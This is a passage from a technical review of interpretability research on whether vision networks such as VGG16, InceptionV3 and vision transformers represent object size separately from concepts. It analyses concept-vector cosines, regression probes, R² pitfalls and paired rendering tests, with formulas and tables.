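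In a mixed set, however, small objects have little effect on the score, because the formula adds areas before dividing. If the probe finds the 16 by 16 square perfectly and misses the 4 by 4 square, the set IoU is 256/272, or 0.94. A probe can therefore score well on mixed sizes while failing completely on small objects, which is a good reason to test each size separately. But the scores for different sizes are not directly comparable.

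The penalty can be severe for Schwalbe's thin leg masks. In a 224-pixel image, a person in the middle of the "far" range is about 65 pixels tall, so the line that marks the leg is about 1.6 pixels wide, compared with about 5.7 pixels for someone in the middle of the "close" range. Each cell of VGG16's 14 by 14 grid is 16 pixels wide. A probe that located both legs equally well, marking a strip one cell wide in exactly the right place, would score about 0.10 for the far leg and 0.36 for the close one.

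### The comparisons between sizes

Schwalbe first trained one vector per body part on the complete dataset and tested it separately on far, middle and close people, in all three networks. The scores differed between the categories, but by no more than she expected from the set IoU penalty, so she found no bias towards one size. She does not calculate how large a difference the penalty should cause. In the strip example, the penalty changes the score by a factor of more than three. If the probe also detected far legs somewhat less reliably than close ones, a researcher could easily mistake that difference for part of the penalty. A score that does not depend on area would avoid this, such as the share of legs on which the probe's highest readout falls within a fixed fraction of the person's height.

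A single vector that works at every size does not rule out case C either, because (1, 1) works at every size in that case. Schwalbe recognised that one vector for all sizes might not be the best vector for any of them. She therefore trained further vectors for AlexNet and VGG16, each on a single size category, and tested each on the same category. If the network had a separate representation for far legs, a vector trained only on far legs should find them better than the general vector does. Restricting the training data could even lower the score, so she concluded that the sizes must share at least part of the representation.

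She also compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the layers where the probes worked best, each single-size vector had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector trained on all sizes. The vectors for far people deviated most.

Next, she tried to rebuild the all-size vector a from the three single-size vectors, choosing the weights by least squares:

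a ≈ w₁v_far + w₂v_middle + w₃v_close

The cosine between the all-size vector a and the best combination of the three single-size vectors never exceeded 0.95, so at least about 10% of a's squared length (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975) lies outside any combination of the three. Schwalbe suggests that training on single sizes loses some information. The complete dataset apparently also included very close people and people of unknown height, so a may contain information from them that was unavailable to the other three vectors.

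Finally, Schwalbe compared the 1×1 kernels with the wider ones, which she scaled to the average person in each category. If 1×1 kernels recognised large body parts only by their texture, the wider ones should help most for people close to the camera. The wider kernels improved the scores in some cases but rarely changed which layer was best, and Schwalbe judged them unnecessary.

Schwalbe concluded from these results that the networks are not biased towards one size and that, from early layers onwards, they use a common representation for small and large instances of a body part. The scores fit this conclusion but also several others, so the argument depends largely on the cosine of 0.7.

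### How different the vectors can be at a cosine of 0.7

A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance, because two random directions in a layer with 256 channels typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. But Schwalbe reports cosines between each single-size vector and the all-size vector, while her question is how the single-size vectors compare with each other. In Case C, the vectors for small and large legs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the all-size vector (1, 1).

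With three size categories, the result is only slightly stronger. Schwalbe's paper does not include the following calculation. Suppose the single-size vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ have length 1, every pair of them has the same cosine ρ, and the all-size vector is their equal mean, m = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3. Then

v₁ · m = (1 + 2ρ)/3

‖m‖² = (3 + 6ρ)/9 = (1 + 2ρ)/3

Dividing the first quantity by the length of m gives the cosine between a single-size vector and the all-size vector:

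cos(v₁, m) = √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

| Cosine between two single-size vectors, ρ | Angle between them | Cosine of each with the all-size vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.58 |
| 0.24 | 76° | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0° | 1 |

A cosine of 0.7 with the all-size vector therefore requires a cosine of only about 0.24 between the single-size vectors. A similar result holds without assuming an equal mean. If all three vectors have a cosine of at least 0.7 with any common vector, their sum has a length of at least 2.1 and a squared length of at least 4.41. The squared length equals 3 plus twice the sum of the three pairwise cosines, so those cosines average at least 0.235. A single pair can be further apart than this average. Two vectors that are each 46 degrees from the all-size vector can be 91 degrees from each other, so the "far" and "close" vectors could in principle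 be at a right angle.

The 0.7 could also come from a layer that represents legs identically at every size. A probe trained on a finite sample of noisy masks does not recover the concept's direction exactly. Suppose each single-size vector is the sum of one common direction u and an error of the same length as u, with all the errors at right angles to u and to one another. Two such vectors then have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with u. If the all-size vector is close to u because it comes from more data, its cosine with each single-size vector is again around 0.7.

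Two more sets of cosines would help decide between these possibilities. The first compares each pair of single-size vectors (far with middle, middle with close, and far with close). The second compares vectors fitted on two random halves of the same size category, which measures how much fits vary within a category. If the far and close vectors have a cosine of 0.5 and the vectors from two halves of the far category also reach only 0.5, there is no sign that size has an effect. If the vectors from the two halves reach 0.95, the drop to 0.5 must come from something that differs between the categories.

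These numbers can also provide a rough correction for noise. If c is the cosine between two sizes, and r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between halves within each size, the cosine without noise is about

c / √(r₁ × r₂)

provided that all the fits use the same number of images and their errors are independent. For c = 0.6 and r₁ = r₂ = 0.8, it is 0.75. Schwalbe had most of the material for such a check, because she trained her probes with five-fold cross-validation, which repeats each fit five times and leaves out a different fifth of the data each time. She reports that the scores varied very little between repetitions. Similar scores do not guarantee similar vectors, however, and any two of the five fits share three quarters of their training data, so their cosine would overstate the agreement between independent samples.

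Even a reliable cosine describes only the probe's weights. Vectors that point in different directions can give the same readout on every image, as (1, 0) and (1, 1) do when the second unit is always zero. A more direct test would apply the vector fitted on far legs to close legs, and the reverse. The swapped vectors would fail completely in case C and succeed in case A. Schwalbe tested her single-size vectors only on the size category they were fitted on.

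### Evidence that the sizes share features

The best argument for Schwalbe's conclusion is that training on a single size did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. In a layer like case C, training on large legs would not help the probe detect small ones, because the two sizes activate different units. If adding large legs to the training data improves the detection of small ones, the two sizes probably share features.

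Training set size may confound this comparison. The all-size vector learned from more photographs, and therefore from more kinds of background, which helps to avoid false alarms at any size. A shortage of leg examples seems an unlikely explanation, since each category had more than 10,000 and a 1×1 kernel on VGG16 has at most 512 weights. A researcher could control for the extra backgrounds by training the all-size vector on a random sample no larger than a single category. Schwalbe's paper reports no such comparison.

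A layer can share features across sizes without being fully size invariant. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to legs of every size, one that responds only to small legs and one only to large legs. A small leg produces activations (2, 1, 0), a large leg produces (2, 0, 1), and each single-size fit returns the corresponding direction. The two vectors then have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and 0.95 with their average, which places the layer between cases A and C. "Mostly size invariant" describes this layer fairly, but not a network whose single-size vectors have a cosine of 0.24.

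The vectors for far and close legs may also be similar partly because all the body-part vectors separate a piece of a person from a background, and so may share a component that means "person". Schwalbe computed cosines between the vectors for different body parts and found none below zero. Legs were relatively similar to feet, and hands to arms, while eyes differed most from the rest. If the vectors for far and close legs were no more similar than those for far legs and far feet, their similarity would be little evidence of how the network represents a leg. In the later layers, where the probes worked best, the vectors for different parts were less alike, so a high cosine between vectors for different sizes is somewhat more informative there.

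The study gives reasonable evidence that AlexNet and VGG16 use some of the same features for large and moderately small body parts, but it does not establish how large the shared portion is. The evidence is weaker for Mask R-CNN, the only object detector of the three, because Schwalbe trained no single-size vectors for it.

### One vector for each image

Schwalbe later worked on a method that does not require choosing size categories in advance. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023, revised for a journal in 2025), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade fit a separate vector to every image and then look for groups among the vectors. They argue that a single vector for "car" may average over distinct kinds of representation, such as "proximate car" and "distant car".

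They also explain why fitting vectors on random subsets of the data would not help. If 10 of 100 car images show distant cars, the chance that a random sample of ten contains at least seven of them is less than one in a million. A researcher who already suspects that size matters can select the distant cars deliberately, as Schwalbe did, but the new method could also reveal a division that nobody had thought of.

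Fitting a local vector works much like Net2Vec with a training set of one image. The loss again weights car and background differently, but these weights are calculated from that image's mask, so car and background have equal total weight whatever the car's size. The researchers compare the predicted and true masks at a resolution of 100 by 100, start all the vector's weights at zero and train for 50 steps. The resulting vector distinguishes this car from this background and may not work on other images.

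They then group the vectors using Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. It starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the variance within clusters, until one remains. The merges form a tree, and the height at which it is cut determines the number of clusters. The average of the vectors in a cluster can serve as a concept vector for new images.

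The experiments covered six networks. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional classifiers, and YOLOv5 is a convolutional object detector. ViT and SWIN are vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that divides an image into patches and combines information between them. DETR is an object detector that adds a transformer to a convolutional network. A transformer layer produces a list of numbers for each patch, and arranging these lists by the patches' original positions gives a grid that the same probe can use.

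Mikriukov and colleagues took 3,212 masks of 19 concepts from the validation images of MS COCO. When they clustered the vectors for "car", they found groups of close, mid-distance and distant cars in both object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, but only close and mid-distance groups in the four classifiers. They suggest this is because ImageNet mostly shows single objects and because the later layers of classifiers have coarse grids that may lose the details of a distant car. For "person", the groups reflected distance as well as pose, clothing, background and activity, with small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing.

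This result and Schwalbe's can both be true, despite their apparent disagreement. A shared component would let one vector detect cars at every distance, while additional size-specific components could still separate the vectors into groups. If the differences between groups matter, several vectors should achieve higher segmentation scores than one. The table shows the average IoU for vehicles in the layer of each network where the researchers looked for groups.

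| Network | Distance groups found for "car" | One Net2Vec vector | Best-matching cluster average |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Close, middle, distant | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| DETR | Close, middle, distant | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| MobileNetV3 | Close, middle | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| EfficientNet | Close, middle | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| SWIN | Close, middle | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| ViT | Close, middle | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The gain is largest in the two networks that had a group of distant cars. This is only weak support for the idea that one vector is not enough for all distances. The clusters behind these scores came from vectors for all concepts together, so they may not match the distance groups. The method also benefits from using the best-matching of several clusters, which is not possible with a single vector. In DETR's last layer, the single vector did better, at 0.52 against 0.47.

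### Whether the clusters follow size

Mikriukov and colleagues identified the distance groups by inspection, choosing the tree's cut height by hand and naming each cluster after looking at its images. They did not measure the size of the cars or report how strongly size was related to cluster membership, so the link between the clusters and distance is plausible but untested.

Other factors could produce the same result. Hierarchical clustering returns clusters even when the vectors vary smoothly, so "close", "middle" and "distant" may be three slices of a continuum. Background could also contribute, because each vector describes the contrast between a car and its surroundings. A distant car usually stands in a wide street scene, while a close one may fill the image. The researchers intended this sensitivity to context and used it to retrieve similar scenes. For example, a query with a cat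 next to a monitor returned other cats near monitors or laptops.

The vectors can also change for reasons unrelated to size or background. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value, the average correlation between the old and new vectors was 0.62 in the DETR layer where they found the distance groups. With 1% noise, it was 0.97. A difference between the vectors of two photographs therefore needs to be compared with the differences that occur even when object size stays the same.

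The fit fails on some small objects. In a test on 950 masks, Mikriukov and colleagues counted a fit as failed when the predicted and true masks had no overlap. They name small masks as one of two main causes, since a small mask can disappear when it is scaled down. In the layers they used to look for groups, 10.2% of the fits failed in ViT and 0.6% in DETR. If many of ViT's failures were distant cars, the missing group may be partly due to the method rather than the network.

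A later study did not find such groups. *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three networks trained on unlabelled street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. One network was trained to remove noise from images, another to produce similar activations for altered versions of the same image, and the third to predict where in an image a patch came from. The researchers fitted local vectors for road, building, vegetation, car and person in each network's deepest layer.

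The vectors formed groups by concept, most clearly in the network trained to remove noise. Its silhouette score was 0.73 out of a maximum of 1, with higher scores meaning more compact and better separated groups. The other two trained networks scored 0.54 and 0.53, and an untrained network scored 0.43. None of the networks showed distinct subgroups within a concept.

This result does not necessarily contradict the distance groups, even though cars in street scenes vary widely in distance. Paulke and colleagues did not examine size, and their set-up was not well suited to finding an effect of it. They reduced the images from 1024 by 2048 pixels to 128 by 256, so a car 80 pixels wide became 10 pixels wide. The method also fits one vector to all the cars in an image. Street scenes often contain both near and distant cars, so this averages out their differences before clustering. Mikriukov and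 colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest fitting separate vectors to individual objects, which would require more detailed masks and careful treatment of the background.

An older check with a different method varied object size, but only together with other changes. In *MACE*, Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) attached a small network to a classifier of animal photographs. This network learns ten concepts per animal without labels, such as a fox's ears, and represents each concept in each image with an embedding of 32 numbers. To check stability, the researchers computed the distances between the embeddings of five concepts in ten fox images that varied in orientation, size and position. Embeddings of the same concept were closer together than embeddings of different concepts.

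This result shows little about the classifier's own representation. The training of the additional network already pulls together the embeddings of one concept and pushes apart those of different ones. For an anchor embedding a, another embedding p of the same concept and an embedding n of a different concept, it minimises

max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 1)

The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to the different concept exceeds the squared distance to the same concept by 1, so the pattern in the fox images is what the training is designed to produce. The check also could not isolate the effect of size, because orientation, size and position varied together.

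A proper test of the local vectors would start with images that contain a single car, so that every vector belongs to one known size. For each car, the researcher would record the logarithm of its relative size and compute how much of the variation in size the clusters account for:

share explained = 1 − (variance of log size within clusters) / (total variance of log size)

The researcher would randomly reassign the vectors to clusters many times, keeping the number of vectors in each cluster fixed, to see how large this share becomes by chance. The researcher would then repeat the calculation on street scenes alone, to reduce the influence of the background, and plot the distance between vectors against the difference in object size. A sudden jump in distance would indicate separate groups, and a steady rise would indicate a continuum.

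The fit also needs a control, because a distant car provides far fewer positive examples than a close one. The researcher could refit the vectors for close cars using only as many grid cells from each car as a distant car covers, leaving out the rest. If these vectors move into the "distant" cluster even though the cars are still large, the cluster comes from the number of training cells rather than the network's response to size.

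## Predicting object size from a layer's activations

A researcher can also train a probe to predict size directly, without concept vectors. Graziani and colleagues did this for InceptionV3 and ResNet50, two convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. They concluded that the intermediate layers carry a lot of information about size and that the networks become invariant to it close to the output, though their results support the second claim less well than the first.

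### Fitting a vector to size

The method resembles fitting a concept vector, except that the label is a number: the relative size r of the one object in the image, measured from its bounding box. After average pooling, a linear regression finds the weights v and the intercept b that best satisfy

r ≈ v · φ(x) + b

Graziani and colleagues call v a regression concept vector, because it extends the CAV from concepts that are present or absent to quantities. They score it on held-out images with the coefficient of determination:

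R² = 1 − Σ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

Here r̂ᵢ is the predicted size for image i and r̄ is the average true size. R² is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the predictions are only as accurate as giving every image the average size. Worse predictions make it negative, with no lower limit. Suppose four test images have relative sizes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Predictions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 give an R² of 0.9, while predictions in exactly the wrong order (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) give −3.

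A high R² means that size can be predicted from the layer's activations. However, v is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so it need not point in the direction the activations move when the object is enlarged. Graziani and colleagues also take a high R² as evidence of covariance, but this doesn't follow because it assumes that the activations move along v.

### Keeping the image resolution fixed

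The easiest way to obtain objects of different sizes is to resize one photograph, but this also changes the resolution. A convolutional network's activations can reveal the resolution even when the image contains no object, because of padding. To compute an activation at the edge of the grid, a convolutional layer needs values from beyond the edge, and most networks use zeros there. Activations near the edge therefore differ from those in the interior.

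Suppose a channel's activations are 0.5 in the outermost ring of cells and 1 everywhere else. On a 10 by 10 grid, the ring contains 36 of the 100 cells, so the pooled activation is 0.82. On a 20 by 20 grid, it contains 76 of the 400 cells, so the pooled activation is 0.905. A regression can therefore predict the size of the grid from the pooled activation.

Graziani and colleagues demonstrated the effect with images of white noise, in which every pixel value is random. They fitted a regression to the widths of five noise images and tested it on 20 others. At mixed0, the first of InceptionV3's eleven "mixed" blocks, R² was close to 1. When they repeated the fit using only cells whose receptive field lay entirely inside the image, which padding doesn't affect, R² fell below 0. Five images are very few for a regression on 256 channels, but five were enough when the border cells were included,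 so padding is the likely source of the width information. The check works only in early layers, because deeper in the network every cell's receptive field extends past the edge of the image, leaving no cells to pool.

A probe trained on resized photographs could appear to detect object size when it was detecting resolution. To prevent this, Graziani and colleagues gave the network every photograph at 299 by 299 pixels and used objects that naturally filled different shares of the picture. The drawback is that other things, such as the background, vary along with size.

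### Scores by layer

The photographs came from three ImageNet classes: 441 of albatrosses, 406 of kites (the bird) and 365 of racing cars. For each class, the regression was fitted on 70% of the images and tested on the rest. One control used the same architecture with random weights, and the other used the trained network but shuffled the sizes among the images before fitting. For albatrosses in InceptionV3, the table gives each layer's number of channels and average R² over 25 runs.

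| Layer | Channels | Trained network | Shuffled sizes | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed0 | 256 | −0.72 | −5.75 | −283 |
| mixed1 | 288 | −2.39 | −20.1 | −331 |
| mixed2 | 288 | −3.12 | −20.6 | −14.4 |
| mixed3 | 768 | 0.59 | −1.81 | −0.47 |
| mixed6 | 768 | 0.79 | −1.62 | −0.54 |
| mixed8 | 1,280 | 0.84 | −0.98 | −0.06 |
| mixed10 | 2,048 | 0.54 | −1.24 | 0.08 |
| Before the softmax | 1,000 | −0.12 | −3.90 | −0.13 |

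The final step, the softmax, turns the network's 1,000 class scores into probabilities. Results were similar for the other two classes and for ResNet50.

Graziani and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first three blocks to small receptive fields, which cover only local textures and small parts of the object. They interpret the drop at the end as the point where the network becomes invariant to size.

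### A use in medical imaging

These scores could be used to adapt a pretrained network to a task in which size matters, by removing the layers after the one whose activations best predict size. Graziani and colleagues tried this on images of breast-cancer tissue at magnifications from 5 to 40 times, predicting the average area of the cell nuclei in pixels. They cut InceptionV3 after mixed8 and ResNet50 after a late block called add15, then added a pooling step and a single output unit to each. The table gives the average error in pixels over ten repetitions.

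| Network | Whole, pretrained | Whole, trained from scratch | Cut, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 81.85 | 82.30 | 54.93 |
| ResNet50 | 70.08 | 95.66 | 54.76 |

The error of the cut networks also varied less between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 pixels, compared with 11 to 12 for the whole pretrained networks.

The researchers also inferred the magnification from the predicted areas and scored the result with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here the cut mattered less for ResNet50, whose kappa rose from 0.610 to 0.623. InceptionV3 improved from 0.435 to 0.571, but training the whole network from scratch had already given 0.560.

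This is a practical gain, but it is weak evidence that the removed layers were invariant to size. InceptionV3's last block still had an R² of 0.54 for albatrosses. The cuts also left 51% fewer parameters to train in InceptionV3 and 19% fewer in ResNet50, which could itself help when training lasts only five epochs. Graziani and colleagues report only one cut per network. Cutting InceptionV3 after several blocks would show whether the error on nuclei follows the R² for birds.

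### What a negative R² shows

If a layer were invariant to size, the best prediction would be the average size, and a well-fitted regression would have an R² close to 0. An R² far below 0 means that the regression learned a pattern from its training images that does not hold for other images. InceptionV3's R² after the softmax was −3,861, but this does not show that the probabilities are more invariant than the scores they were computed from. Most of the 1,000 probabilities are close to zero for most photographs, so the regression probably gave some of them enormous weights based on a few images.

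The shuffled control is a better test of invariance than the sign of R². If the activations carried no information about size, fits to the real and shuffled sizes should score about the same. Before the softmax, R² averaged −0.12 with the real sizes and −3.90 with the shuffled ones, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.86 over the 25 runs. The class scores therefore carried some information about the size of the albatross. After the softmax, the averages were −3,861 and −11,077 with even larger standard deviations, so that comparison is inconclusive.

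The negative scores in the first three blocks probably have a statistical cause too. With 70% of 441 photographs, the regression had about 309 training images, barely more than the number of weights in those blocks. Least squares then fits the peculiarities of the training images almost exactly, with large weights that do badly on new ones. Suppose the activations are normally distributed and unrelated to size. An ordinary least-squares fit of d weights to n images, with d smaller than n − 2, then has an expected R² of roughly

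−d / (n − d − 2)

For n = 309, this is −5.0 with 256 channels and −15.2 with 288. The shuffled fits scored −5.75, −20.1 and −20.6, so overfitting accounts for most of their distance below 0.

The same overfitting inflates the error of the fits to the real sizes, and a rough correction is possible. The quantity 1 − R² is the regression's error relative to the error of always predicting the average. Dividing its value for the real sizes by its value for the shuffled ones approximately cancels the inflation:

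R² with unlimited images ≈ 1 − (1 − R²_real) / (1 − R²_shuffled)

At mixed0, this is 1 − 1.72/6.75, or 0.75. For the next two blocks, it is 0.84 and 0.81. Graziani and colleagues do not make this calculation, and its assumptions hold only approximately for real activations. But it suggests that albatross size could be predicted from the activations from the first block onwards, at least in these photographs. This is consistent with Lu and Golomb's finding that the early layers of a ResNet reflect size in the image.

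The score rises from −3.12 at mixed2 to 0.59 at mixed3, where the number of channels also jumps from 288 to 768. When weights outnumber images, many weight vectors fit the training images perfectly, and standard software returns the one with the smallest weights, which makes much smaller errors on new images. The score for shuffled sizes improves at the same block, from −20.6 to −1.81, although the activations carry no information about shuffled sizes. The scores therefore do not show where in the network information about size first appears. Penalising large weights, with the strength of the penalty chosen by cross-validation, would make the layers easier to compare.

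A linear probe can also miss size information that a layer encodes nonlinearly, as Graziani and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose objects of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a two-unit layer the activations (1, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each size produces a different pair of activations, so a lookup table could recover size without error. But neither unit is correlated with size, so the best linear prediction is always the average size, 2.5, and R² is 0.

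### What a high R² shows

Average pooling makes a channel's value grow with the area an object covers, so the object's size can be predicted from that value even when the channel's response on the object is the same at every size. A bird's size can be predicted just as well from a channel that responds to sky, because a larger bird leaves less sky in the image.

Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues had recognised the problem of covered area a year earlier, in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs* (2020). They argued that a probe relying on covered area alone would fail on a new kind of object, because different channels respond to different objects. To test this, they fitted a regression at mixed8 on 220 albatross images and applied it to all three classes. They predicted the square root of the area ratio, so their scores are not directly comparable with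 the later ones. They also tried a Lasso regression, whose penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values set the weights of all but about 40 of the 1,280 channels to zero.

| Test images | R², ordinary regression | R², Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Albatross | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kite | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Racing car | 0.09 | 0.56 |

The Lasso result for cars shows that some channels track size for both birds and vehicles, but it does not rule out the background as the source. Channels that respond to open sky or blurred surroundings would become less active as any object filled more of the frame. Albatrosses and kites both tend to appear against the sky, which may partly explain why the probe transferred better to kites than to cars. Andrearczyk and colleagues considered using only the activations at the object's centre, but found this difficult because that point can be far from the centre of its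 box. A researcher with a mask of the object could average the activations over only the cells it covers, so that neither the covered area nor the visible background would directly affect the average.

The researchers also compared the directions of the size vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.66 between two Lasso fits on albatrosses, 0.41 between albatrosses and kites, and 0.23 between albatrosses and racing cars. The 0.66 measures how much fits vary within one class, which Schwalbe's study of body parts did not report. If the vectors for cars are as noisy as those for albatrosses, correcting for noise raises the similarity between the two classes from 0.23 to about 0.34. The network's code for size therefore seems to be partly shared between classes and partly specific to each.

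### Readable size in newer and untrained networks

A linear probe can reach a high R² even on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, cite a mathematical result that a linear probe can recover almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input, given enough random features. They tested how far this applies to vision transformers, using drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The probes predicted the figures' positions, so the experiment is evidence about linear probing but not about size.

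For DINOv3, a transformer trained on images without labels, the average R² was 0.88. An untrained copy reached 0.33 when the regression used a fixed penalty on large weights and 0.66 when cross-validation chose the penalty. Fitting the untrained network's probe better thus considerably reduced the apparent advantage of training. This weakens Graziani and colleagues' conclusion that an untrained architecture contains no information about size. They inferred this from the low scores of their random-weight networks, but those scores may also reflect a poor fit.

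A probe's R² also reveals nothing about how much of the layer's activity follows the property. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore reverse the regression and predict the activations from the known properties z of the scene:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖φ(x) − Wz − μ‖² / E‖φ(x) − E[φ(x)]‖²

W and μ are the weights and intercept of the reversed regression, and E is the average over images. R²_rev can be low even when a probe can predict size perfectly. For example, suppose one unit equals object size and has variance 1, and a second unit is unrelated to size and has variance 99. R²_rev for size is then only 0.01.

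On DINOv3, the figures' positions gave an R²_rev of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy. R²_rev and an ordinary probe's R² can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the ordinary R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while R²_rev fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Position was easier to read from the larger models' activity but accounted for a smaller share of it.

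Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, measured such shares with images in which they controlled the object's size. They rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, each at 40 sizes, and split a layer's activations into three parts:

φ = (effect of the model) + (effect of size) + remainder

The effect of a size is the average over all models at that size, and the effect of a model is its average over all sizes, both measured as deviations from the overall average. The remainder is whatever their sum does not explain, such as a response to size that differs between an armchair and a stool. The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. Aubry and Russell repeated the analysis with rotation and with position in place of size. They found the same trend across layers each time and published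 the average of the three analyses. The shares for AlexNet were as follows.

| Layer | Size, rotation or position | Model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 (last convolutional stage) | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| fc6 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |

The first column falls with depth but stays well above zero. Because the values are shares, part of the fall may come from growing differences between models rather than a weaker response to size. The remainder is large in every layer, so much of the activity depends on the particular combination of a model with its size, rotation or position.

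### Discarding size or encoding it separately

Schwalbe found mostly size-invariant concept vectors in AlexNet and VGG16, while object size can be predicted from the activations of InceptionV3 and ResNet50. These results are compatible if size and the concept occupy different directions, as in case A of the two-unit example. A network can tolerate changes in size either by discarding the size information or by keeping it in a direction that does not affect the readout for "leg".

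Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, give each strategy its own score. For size, the formulas are

invariance = 1 − V_size / V_total

factorization = 1 − V_overlap / V_size

V_size is the variance in the activations when only size changes, and V_total is the variance over all images. The researchers average out the effect of size, then find the directions that contain 90% of the remaining variance, which comes from other properties. V_overlap is the part of V_size that lies in those directions. The table applies the formulas to cases A and B and to a layer that gives (2, 2) for every leg and (0, 2) for everything else.

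| Layer | Invariance to size | Factorization of size | Does the readout of (1, 0) change with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size discarded | 1 | Undefined, since V_size is 0 | No |
| Case A | 0.50 | 1 | No |
| Case B | 0.58 | 0.89 | Yes |

Case B has a higher invariance score than case A, even though the readout for "leg" changes with size only in case B. The stronger response to large legs adds more to the total variance than to the variance from size. A researcher who looked only at invariance would rank the two layers in the wrong order.

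Lindsey and Issa computed factorization and invariance scores for many networks, starting from 100 scenes and varying the background, the lighting, the object's pose or the camera's viewpoint. The final layers of trained networks had higher factorization for all four factors than the final layer of an untrained ResNet-50. Training typically increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced it for pose and viewpoint. The networks thus tended to keep information about an object's placement in separate directions instead of discarding it. Object size varied only together with other factors, because pose changes combined rotation, position and a change in size by a factor of up to 1.6 either way, and viewpoint changes came from cropping the image.

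They also tested whether the separation matters for recognition, using recordings from two areas of the monkey visual cortex. They rotated the average responses to different objects so that they overlapped with the directions in which responses to a single object varied. This left the invariance score unchanged but made a linear classifier much worse at identifying the objects.

Factorization and the difference in pooling are therefore both plausible explanations for why size can be read from the activations while concept vectors hardly depend on it. Graziani and colleagues averaged over the whole grid, which makes the area an object covers readable, whereas Schwalbe's probe evaluated each position separately. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher would have to fit a size vector and a concept vector to the same layer's activations without averaging over the grid, and then check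 on held-out images of legs whether the "leg" readout changes with size.

The cosine between the two vectors cannot replace this check. In the earlier example of filters and patterns, the second unit is 1 for small objects and 3 for large ones, so the vector (0, 1) predicts size perfectly. The leg filter (1, −1) has a cosine of −0.71 with this size vector, but it gives the same readout for small and large legs. The vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 0 with the size vector, but its readout changes with size.

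## Changing only the object's size and measuring the shift along the concept vector

Photographs of small and large legs usually differ in background as well as size, so a difference between their readouts could come from the scene. A paired test removes most of this ambiguity. The researcher takes an image x, makes a second version T(x) in which the object is smaller and everything else stays the same, and passes both through the network. If Δz = φ(x) − φ(T(x)) is the change in the activations, the shift in the concept's readout is

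v · Δz = v · φ(x) − v · φ(T(x))

If a leg's readout falls from 3 to 2 when the leg is shrunk, the shift is 1. The test compares each object with itself, so differences between people, clothes and streets cancel out. Schwalbe, by contrast, compared vectors fitted on different people in different photographs. The weak point of a paired test is T, because no method of making the pairs changes only the size.

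### Rendering, pasting and generating the pairs

Shrinking an object uncovers background, so the measured shift depends partly on what that background contains. Suppose a probe adds up evidence over a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell showing the leg contributes 1. If the leg shrinks from 16 cells to 4 and the 12 uncovered cells show empty sky that contributes 0, the readout falls by 12. If they show fence posts that contribute 0.5 each, it falls by only 6, even though the leg shrank by the same amount. Repeating the test on many backgrounds averages out this effect, and reading the probe only where the object is avoids most of it.

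When an object shrinks in a rendered scene, the renderer can show the correct background behind it. *PUG* (2023) uses the Unreal Engine, a game engine, to produce photorealistic scenes with precise control over their contents, because a lack of realism had limited the use of synthetic images. A small rendered object also loses detail much as it would in front of a camera. But different ways of shrinking the object have different side effects. Moving the camera back shrinks the background too. Moving the object away changes its shadow and the place where it meets the ground. Scaling the object in place keeps the camera and background fixed but can make an adult the size of a doll. Lu and Golomb found that late layers mostly reflect real-world size, so a network could respond to the doll-sized adult as a different kind of object.

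*SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) uses 614 objects from 62 classes, cut out of real photographs and each pasted onto two uncluttered nature backgrounds. In the size tests, the object is upright in the centre and covers from 1% to 100% of the image in steps of 1%. The background and image resolution stay fixed, but sharpness may change because enlarging a small cut-out blurs it. The scene can also be implausible, such as a household object in a meadow.

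The researchers kept only images with at least 95% of the object inside the frame. Two backgrounds and 100 sizes for each object would give 122,800 images, but the size set has 92,884. The missing quarter must be mostly images at larger sizes, since a small object in the centre cannot reach the edge. An average over the larger sizes therefore covers a different selection of objects from an average over the smaller ones. Computing the shift separately for each object avoids this problem.

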